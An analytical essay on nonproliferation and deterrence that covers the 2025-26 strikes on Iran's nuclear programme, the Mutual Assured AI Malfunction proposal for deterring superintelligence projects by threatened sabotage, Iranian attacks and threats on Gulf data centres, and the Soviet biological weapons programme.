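Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment plants. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency suggested a delay of months, but the Pentagon soon put the delay at one to two years. According to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants. These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Iran would need years to rebuild three industrial plants, but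 far fewer machines to finish enriching the material it already has.

The strikes probably did not destroy most of that material. When the attack began, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect it. ThePrint reported that by February 2026 the agency and Western governments believed most of the 60% uranium was intact, much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the war. The IAEA cancelled its first inspection of the plant when the attack began, and a year later it still did not know exactly where the plant was.

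Jeffrey Lewis, who founded Arms Control Wonk, expected Iran to value "stealth, not speed" after the strikes (quoted in Salem, 2025, *Iran's nuclear program will value "stealth, not speed," many facilities left standing*). Iran could hide work at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes as a candidate site for a new centrifuge programme.

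### Sanctions return and inspectors stay out

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July 2025. In late August Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback clause, weeks before it would have expired. On 9 September Iran agreed in Cairo on steps to let inspectors return, but it never carried them out. The UN sanctions came back at the end of that month. Russia and China, which had voted for the original sanctions, rejected their return as invalid. In November the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium, and Iran then formally ended the Cairo agreement.

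American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, advising on verification. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. One stated aim was to destroy the nuclear programme, but the IAEA's June reports differed very little from those it issued before the war, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*.

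A ceasefire followed in April. In June the two governments reached a preliminary agreement under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) attributes these terms to US officials who read the draft to journalists. The agreement soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

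On 9 September the IAEA's board finally voted, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, to report the non-compliance to the Security Council. This time Russia and China, which can both veto new measures there, voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran's ambassador said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian offered to accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

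Inspectors have occasionally visited undamaged sites. In the quarter before the board's November meeting, they saw only the Bushehr power plant (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). The four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium remains at one site (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*), but it cannot check. Iran's security chief has ruled out sending any enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

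In late November Trump told reporters that any new strike would hit Pickaxe Mountain, although the United States had seen no real activity there. By 1 December the United States was blockading Iran's ports, Iran was obstructing shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump had said of a settlement, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*).

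### Did force work?

The case for the strikes is that Iran was very close to having material for several bombs and no longer is. It has lost its three known working enrichment plants and many experienced scientists. Iranian officials said after the 2025 war that the country had stopped enriching, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise. Diplomacy had been failing for years, as shown by Iran's growing stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, which no other country without nuclear weapons has produced. Even if the United States had stayed in the 2015 agreement, the limits on centrifuges would have begun to expire around now.

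However, the bombing destroyed the machines but probably left the most valuable uranium. That uranium needs so little further enrichment that a hidden hall of 200 of Iran's better centrifuges, each doing about five units of enrichment work a year, could produce enough for one bomb in about three weeks. Iran would first have to recover the uranium unseen, and would then have fewer experts and workshops than before to turn it into a weapon. That could take a long time, but outsiders no longer have the inspections that would show whether Iran has started.

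Before the strikes, inspectors could at least visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium stock. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that without inspections each government relies on its own intelligence, so there are no agreed facts to negotiate from. Iran may have a reason for secrecy even if it isn't building a weapon, because a full report on where the uranium is would help inspectors but also show Israel and the United States where to aim. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal safeguards would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". The second round of bombing began less than four weeks later and can only have strengthened that view.

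The effect on Iran's motives is harder to establish. The United States abandoned an agreement that Iran was keeping, then bombed Iran twice during negotiations. A government in that position has stronger reasons to want a deterrent, as Iraq did after Israel destroyed its reactor in 1981, but also stronger reasons to fear being caught. There is no public evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb, but with inspectors shut out, this is a much weaker sign that it hasn't than it was in 2016.

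The 2015 agreement held for about three and a half years before Iran began to exceed its limits. During that time, Iran had too little enriched uranium for one bomb, inspectors could confirm this, and nobody died to achieve it. The strikes have so far stopped known enrichment for almost 18 months, but the attackers fought two wars to do it, the second because the first had not resolved the dispute. On this record, the agreement worked better while it lasted, but one government could wreck it by leaving, and by June 2025 nobody had managed to negotiate a replacement.

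## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence by the threat of sabotage

The United States and Israel bombed existing Iranian enrichment plants. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025, three months before the first of those campaigns, proposes threatening such attacks earlier, to deter any state from trying to build superintelligence on its own. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself.

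### The argument

1. A state that alone controls superintelligence could develop new weapons fast enough to overpower its rivals, and might even neutralise their nuclear forces.
2. A state that loses control of its superintelligence endangers its rivals along with itself.
3. Rivals are therefore in danger whether or not the owner keeps control. They would be safe only if it kept control and then chose to spare them, and they can't count on that.
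4. Sabotaging an AI project is fairly easy.
5. Rivals will therefore sabotage a project that is getting close to superintelligence, because waiting is worse.
6. A state that expects this has much less reason to try.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, whether or not any government has said so. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they suggested that Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if China came close to superintelligence, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond to an American project in the same way. They noted that Putin has little chance of building superintelligence first. The best a state in that position can hope for is that nobody builds it.

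Some critics doubt that any state could get far enough ahead to dominate. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who both work on AI policy, wrote in April 2025 that American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of months could become overwhelming through an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research done entirely by AI systems. The political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence.

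Nobody yet knows whether a rival's AI could disarm a government, but the argument doesn't require certainty, because a government may act on a modest chance. It does have to take the possibility seriously. Rendall and colleagues expect most policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident that governments will take it seriously, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

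### From espionage to missile strikes

States would begin with espionage to find out what a rival is doing. They could move on to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a project's work, much as Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges. They could then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues treat missile strikes on data centres as a last resort that states will probably not need. In the worst case, a state could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

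A secret attack can delay a project, but it can't deter an owner who blames the damage on bad luck, as Iran did for months. Hendrycks and Khoja rightly argue that the owner doesn't have to know who was responsible. But the owner does have to know that the damage was deliberate, so the saboteurs eventually have to let the attack be discovered.

Across the original paper and the later reply, Hendrycks and his co-authors set several conditions for keeping these threats stable:

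- Rivals tell each other which activities would provoke which response, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.
- They build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.
- They develop cyberattacks in advance, so that they have something to use before missiles.
- They avoid burying or heavily defending their AI projects, since others could see this as preparation for a bid for dominance.
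- They let each other check what data centres are doing, for example by verifying the location of chips, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs a chatbot.

Asking a great power to leave its most valuable industry exposed to attack is strange, but it has a precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. However, each could still retaliate with thousands of warheads, whereas a state that leaves its data centres exposed relies on its rivals' restraint and good judgement.

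### Preventing instead of retaliating

The name invites a comparison with nuclear deterrence, but the two threats work differently:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When the threatened attack comes | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival has superintelligence |
| What the attacker must know | Who launched the first attack | How close the rival's project is |
| What the target loses | Its cities | Its AI project |
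| What keeps the standoff stable | Weapons that survive a first strike | Data centres that stay vulnerable |

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the distinction and use it to answer critics who object that MAIM lacks MAD's guaranteed retaliation. They describe a MAIM attack as preemptive, although it would be preventive, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison has become less encouraging since they wrote in September 2025, because the United States and Israel have fought a second war over the programme without settling the matter. Iran also could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China or the United States could.

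In a 2025 commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI Advantage*, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised what may be the most damaging objection to this form of deterrence. They argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having rivals destroy it. If so, the threat gives it no reason to stop, and it may as well continue. Nuclear deterrence is different because a state considering an attack can keep its cities by not attacking.

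Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that continues its project despite it. The state has to divert money from research to protection, and it may avoid the riskiest methods if those are the most likely to provoke an attack. If it refuses all demands to explain itself, its rivals also learn something about its intentions.

The strength of the RAND objection depends on the type of attack. A state that stops voluntarily keeps its chips and can go on selling ordinary AI services, so it has much to lose from a missile strike. It has little to lose from a cyberattack that only spoils one training run, because it can start the run again. Missile strikes would harm the target most, but they are also the attack its rivals would be most reluctant to carry out.

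### Where the line would be

Several critics object that MAIM has no clear threshold, so a state can't know what would get its project attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to be a threshold and propose the intelligence recursion instead. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help.

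David Abecassis, writing for MIRI in April 2025, thought a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. They add that if the recursion is too late a threshold, states that can already inspect each other's projects could agree on an earlier one.

They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. But a vague threshold is much harder to respect when the activity is hard to see. Everyone notices a blackout, but outsiders can't easily tell whether AI systems are doing nine-tenths of a company's research or all of it. The company could also keep one person approving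 each step and truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous.

A treaty could define more clearly in advance what is intolerable, and MIRI's draft treaty allows force as a last resort to enforce it. Without an agreement, each government would act on its own idea of what is intolerable, and its rival might learn what that is only when attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and say that when all other communication fails, a government can use an early and limited attack to signal that its rival has gone too far. That only works if the rival correctly guesses which of its many activities provoked the attack.

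### What an alarm is worth

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that even a clear threshold is no use if states can't see who has crossed it. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and the Center for AI Safety funds. Arnold thinks MAIM is a good starting point, but he expects governments both to miss dangerous projects and to see danger where there is none.

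One reason is that chips, computing power and data centres, the easiest things to count, are unreliable measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with much less money and hardware than its American competitors used, partly thanks to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. It is just as easy to overestimate a country's progress, because one that stockpiles chips may only be planning a national cloud computing service.

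Arnold also points to the number of places to watch. At least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models in 2025, some of them at several sites. A breakthrough at any of them could come faster than spies could report and confirm it. A project's owner also has good reason to spread false information that makes the project look less advanced. Spying also causes trouble, because a government that discovers foreign agents in its laboratories can't tell whether they came to check on its progress or to steal its work.

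A made-up example shows how misleading an alarm can be. Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival's new data centre houses a dangerous project. Its methods would detect a dangerous project 80% of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm over 10% of harmless ones. If the alarm goes off, the probability that the project is dangerous is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 30%

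Among 1,000 such sites, 50 would be dangerous. The service would raise the alarm over 40 of them, miss the other ten, and raise false alarms over 95 harmless sites. A government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless site about seven times out of ten.

If the service never missed a dangerous project, the chance that an alarm was correct would rise only from 30% to 34%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 81%. A second alarm from an equally accurate source would raise it from 30% to 77%, but only if the two sources were independent. That is hard to ensure, because two agencies may be looking at the same chip shipments or be fooled by the same deception.

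A government might still attack at 30%. Let p be the probability that the project is dangerous, L the loss if it succeeds, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If the attack is sure to work, it looks worthwhile when

p × L > C

At 30%, this holds if L is more than about 3.4 times C. At 5%, before any alarm has gone off, L has to be more than 20 times C. The higher the stakes that MAIM's supporters describe, the weaker the evidence a government needs before it attacks. A government that sees a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its existence could easily put L above 20 times C, and would then have an argument for attacking with no specific evidence.

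Arnold adds that both sides can follow this reasoning. If a state expects an attack because its rival wrongly thinks that state is close to superintelligence, it may attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could drive states to escalate too early or by mistake, but they blame this on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM. They argue that states would fear each other's projects even if nobody had written the MAIM paper, and that mutual inspection would help them tell harmless projects from dangerous ones. They are right that inspection would help by reducing false alarms, but a government that believes it should sabotage threatening projects will do more damage when responding to a false alarm than a government that only protests.

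### Whether a damaged project stays down

Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. Missiles can destroy a data centre, but a trained model is a file, and its owner can keep copies elsewhere. An owner with a recent copy and enough chips can continue the programme. Similarly, the strikes on Iran wrecked its centrifuges but probably left most of its highly enriched uranium.

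The delay depends mostly on how many chips survive. If an attack destroys three-quarters of them, a 100-day training run takes 400 days on the rest. The delay is shorter if the owner can replace the chips. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that the chip supply is a weakness, since they think powerful states could block it for months or years. A series of delays might be enough, because on their account MAIM only needs to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a system of verification.

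A state could, however, try to protect its project from attack by spreading training runs over many small sites, burying its computers or defending them with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that this would be practical soon. They argue that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be buried easily, and that protecting a project would take so much time and effort that it would become much less competitive. Their case is weaker against dispersal, which doesn't require putting a large data centre underground.

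Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to deterrence than to racing, because mutual sabotage slows both sides down instead of speeding them up. But they worry that AI could improve defences by making computer networks more secure and helping guards catch insiders. Once a project could resist hackers and saboteurs, its rivals would have only missiles left, which they think would be dangerously unstable. MAIM could therefore become more violent, even if it begins with cyberattacks that kill nobody.

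### Attacking a nuclear power

China and the United States, which have the leading AI projects, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They make an exception for one side's leading AI systems visibly improving themselves. The other government might then risk nuclear war to prevent its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

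That exception leaves a gap, because an attack on a data centre would seem out of all proportion early on, so threatening one isn't very believable. Once the danger is plain enough to make the threat believable, there may be little time left to act and great pressure to act drastically. Cyberattacks fill some of this gap, because states already carry them out against each other without starting wars, but they are also the easiest attacks for a project to recover from.

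The RAND commentary calls the threat to sabotage another country's AI work "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals would only be defending themselves. They expect norms to change as national security officials understand what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The precedents for such sabotage are mixed at best. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor but imposed no penalty. Whatever the law says, a Chinese or American government whose data centres were attacked would probably respond without waiting for a legal opinion.

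Hendrycks and Khoja warn that protecting data centres too well could be more dangerous than leaving them vulnerable. If a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, lost all hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models, it might prefer outright war while it still had a chance of winning. Leaving data centres vulnerable would reassure it. This is a serious argument for restraint in protecting them, but any government would probably struggle to justify that restraint to voters after a successful attack.

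Two of the RAND critics have since offered alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that states restrain themselves, reassure each other and make themselves more resilient, instead of threatening preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to prepare for advanced AI, whoever builds it, instead of trying to win or slow the race. The United States would do this by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

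A state can pursue resilience without guessing what is in a rival's data centre, which is a great advantage. Resilience makes sense if a lead in AI brings a large but manageable military advantage. It would do much less good if a superintelligence could overcome any defence, the possibility that led Hendrycks and colleagues to propose deterrence by sabotage. Resilience also conflicts with their advice, because a state is harder to deter when its AI industry is harder to disrupt.

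### A reason to hide

Project owners who expect sabotage have a reason to hide their work. Iraq hid its nuclear work after the Osirak raid, and Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed plants. An AI developer could likewise keep its best models internal and publish less.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments won't accept foreign inspectors without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one, because an owner who can show that a project is harmless is less likely to see it destroyed. This holds if the project is harmless and its owner trusts rivals to accept the evidence. But inspections also reveal where the chips are and how well the owner protects them, and Iran has already refused normal safeguards for a similar reason.

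### Iranian attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second bombing campaign against Iran. It was the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud computing provider. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that drones directly hit two of the centres, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), while the third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a drone that landed nearby. Water from the firefighting caused further damage.

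Amazon divides its data centres in each region into separate zones, so that if one fails, the others can take over. In the UAE the strikes disabled two of the three zones. Several large banks and payment companies, and the ride-hailing service Careem, reported disruptions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The effects were mostly local, but Amazon sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost data.

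Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted US military work there, which Amazon would neither confirm nor deny. Although Iran was not trying to stop an AI project, the attack is useful evidence of how vulnerable data centres are. They are too big to hide, and their guards and fences cannot stop drones. Iran, which is far weaker than China or the United States, disabled some of them for more than six months. The disruption at the banks also supports the advice to keep dangerous AI work separate from everything else, because an attack on a shared data centre harms people unconnected to the project.

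On 3 April Iran threatened a site meant for frontier AI. The Revolutionary Guards released a video that zoomed in on Stargate UAE, a complex that OpenAI and several partners were building near Abu Dhabi. A general promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of technology companies in the region with American shareholders if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The site's planned capacity was up to 1,000 MW, enough to run about 770,000 H100s.

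Iranian officials have since repeated the threat. In October Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, named data centres, AI computing sites and fibre-optic cables as possible targets if the United States resumed its attacks, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. On 30 November he told CNN that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). He predicted a crash worse than that of 1929. IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* notes that he named no specific sites and did not say anyone had ordered an attack.

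Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, found no evidence for Rezaei's prediction. Gulf states have shown they can intercept many missiles and drones, and the International Energy Agency expects about half of the world's data centre market to be in the United States by 2030. Andreas Krieg of King's College London still thinks the warning should be taken seriously. He believes Rezaei was also addressing Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha, which have staked a lot on AI and could urge Washington not to attack.

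These threats resemble nuclear deterrence more than MAIM. Iran is threatening the data centres to prevent an air war and has not asked anyone to stop building AI. Nobody can tell yet whether the threat works. Trump said on 29 November that there should be no new attack on Iran before Israel had a stable government, which suggests he had other reasons to wait.

The UAE has already responded to the danger. In September, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the country was replacing its single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Global Times reports only that the UAE was considering this, along with air defences and underground protection. Either way, within a few months planners had started moving towards dispersal, which would make MAIM harder to enforce. The redesign will probably cost more and take longer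 than one big campus, as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect, but the threat has not persuaded the UAE to give up the project.

### No government has adopted the doctrine

No government has publicly adopted MAIM. The Center for AI Safety has promoted the strategy with a supporter's statement that "policymakers must put this strategy into action". A former Obama administration official has called for considering strikes on Chinese data centres, but he does not speak for the US government. Washington and Beijing have instead agreed on their channel for AI incidents, which involves no threats against AI projects. Iran has made the most explicit official threats against AI data centres so far, but for reasons other than MAIM.

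Governments may have secret sabotage plans. American and Chinese cyber commands have probably studied each other's data centres, since both countries prepare attacks on many kinds of infrastructure. But a secret plan can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, and MAIM is supposed to prevent attacks through deterrence.

Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that no announcement is necessary, because they think states will behave this way by default. The events of 2026 neither confirm nor refute that. American companies made rapid progress, yet there is no public evidence that China or Russia sabotaged them. Perhaps they didn't think the danger was close enough, or didn't believe in it, or thought they could catch up by stealing the models. They may also have carried out sabotage that nobody has discovered.

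## The Soviet biological weapons programme: a ban without inspectors

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats of sabotage will hold back superintelligence until states can agree on limits and verify them. States agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 but left verification for later. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, but its leaders had already approved a secret expansion of their germ weapons programme, which became the largest in history. Western governments suspected the programme for years before a senior scientist defected in 1989 and told them how big it was.

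### What the convention bans

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union became its depositaries, which keep the treaty's official papers. Article I, reproduced in *Biological Weapons* by the UN disarmament centre UNRCPD, bans any biological agent or toxin whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention has no list of forbidden germs. Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

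A definition based on purpose doesn't go out of date, because it covers germs discovered or engineered after 1972. But it makes dual use a problem in nearly every case. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, so an outsider has to judge whether the quantity is reasonable and what the owner intends. The American atomic energy plan of 1946 avoided such judgements by banning national enrichment plants outright, but nobody could ban fermenters, because drug companies and breweries need them.

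A party that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, according to a summary in *Biological Weapons Convention*, by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The treaty's three depositaries all have permanent seats on the Council, so each can veto an investigation of itself. In 2022 Russia became the first country to use Article VI, accusing the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

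The convention has no inspectors because the Americans and Soviets deleted on-site verification from Britain's draft, along with a ban on research, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The paper summarises the standard history of the programme, which Milton Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas.

The Soviet government had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. The United States accepted a treaty without inspections because it had already announced, in November 1969, that it was ending its own offensive programme. Its military leaders saw little use for biological weapons, which act slowly and unpredictably, and they had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Many officials also doubted that inspections could work. The United States therefore gave up nothing it still wanted by signing, and a weak ban seemed better than no ban.

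### Biopreparat

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. Much of the new work took place under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the government set up in 1973. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* describes Biopreparat's staff as split roughly evenly between developing weapons and working on cures and antidotes. Because the medical work was real, it was a much better cover than a fake factory would have been.

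Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, divided between Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. FAS estimates that 25,000 to 32,000 people worked on the programme at its peak, about four times as many as worked on Iraq's nuclear programme at its largest.

The programme also kept at least seven or eight plants ready to begin production if the government expected a major war with the United States. Together, they could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. An inspector who visited one of these plants in peacetime might have found no weapons.

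By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents, along with spray tanks and small bombs for delivering them by aircraft. Aircraft carrying these weapons could have reached Europe and China, but no part of the United States except Alaska. FAS also lists long-range missiles among the delivery systems, but Leitenberg found no evidence of an intercontinental missile with a biological warhead.

Why the Soviet leaders wanted all this is still unclear. One theory is that American deception was to blame. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After the American programme ended, a double agent told Moscow that it was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News,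 2012) reported that the two historians suggested in their book that the Soviet Union may have expanded its anthrax production in response to the false information.

Leitenberg doesn't think the deception caused the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he obtained, which date from 1986 to 1992, contain no mention of the deception, and the former officials he interviewed gave him no reason to think it had mattered. Papers written so long afterwards are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. But the Soviet programme was already more than 40 years old by then, and Soviet spies searched for two decades without finding the American sites that were supposed to justify it.

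### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 km east of Moscow. That October a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported rumours of a germ accident, and a few months later it reported an explosion at a secret military site. US analysts rechecked satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a base called Compound 19, as well as a visit by the Soviet defence minister. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) contains the declassified reports. In October 1979 the CIA thought there was too little evidence to blame a weapons agent. The following year it called the evidence circumstantial but "compelling".

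When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten contaminated meat. It treated the outbreak as an internal health matter, outside the convention's duty to consult. The cover story was plausible because anthrax had occurred naturally among the region's livestock since before the revolution, and animals had died in the spring of the outbreak. The authorities had also acted as if the story were true, putting up posters warning against uninspected meat and confiscating meat at checkpoints, while the KGB took away the hospital records.

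Western experts were divided. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence, but it did not convince him. US analysts assumed that inhaled anthrax kills within days, so they attributed the later deaths to meat from infected cattle. Meselson saw no evidence of the intestinal anthrax that meat would cause, so he doubted the second-hand sources behind the whole account. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. US agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge that Meselson helped to discredit.

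In 1988 Soviet doctors visiting the United States described 96 anthrax cases, of which 79 were intestinal and 64 were fatal. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about the disease, and a year later he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

He kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia let him bring a team there in 1992 and 1993. The hospital records were missing, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, started from a list of 68 names that the government had compiled to compensate the families. They checked it against gravestones and the notes that Russian pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies, and asked relatives and survivors where each patient had been in early April.

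The team could establish both home and workplace for 66 patients, some of whom had survived. Of these, 57 had probably spent the day in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more had lived in the strip. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 km away.

The study worked out the date from five victims who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first person fell ill on 4 April. Local airport records showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. During the rest of April it blew from that direction less than 2% of the time. Contaminated meat would not explain why the victims lined up with the wind. In The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*,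 Meselson called the study "definitive proof", although it contradicted his own earlier view.

US intelligence had correctly traced the outbreak to the base, but it was wrong to blame contaminated meat for the later cases. The last patients fell ill about six weeks after the release because inhaled spores can lie dormant for weeks. Early reports of an explosion were also wrong. Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and run the machines for several hours without replacing it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

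The study settled where the anthrax came from, but it could not establish that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, because the legality of the work depended on its purpose. Meselson estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram had escaped, which could have come from permitted work on a vaccine. American weapons experts thought pounds must have escaped, which would point to mass production. The physical evidence had taken 15 years to collect, and investigators still needed people who had worked in the programme to confirm that Compound 19 was an anthrax factory.

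### Two defectors and a private protest

The first important witness was Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. According to FAS, he revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Satellites had not helped much, because a laboratory that engineers plague looks like any other laboratory from above.

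In the spring of 1990 Britain and the United States privately asked the Soviet government to close the programme, without telling the public or going to the Security Council. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 further approaches between May 1990 and July 1991, by President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and their ministers and ambassadors, among others. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. His government had begun discussing it in 1986, under the heading "Special Problems", and had considered destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme.

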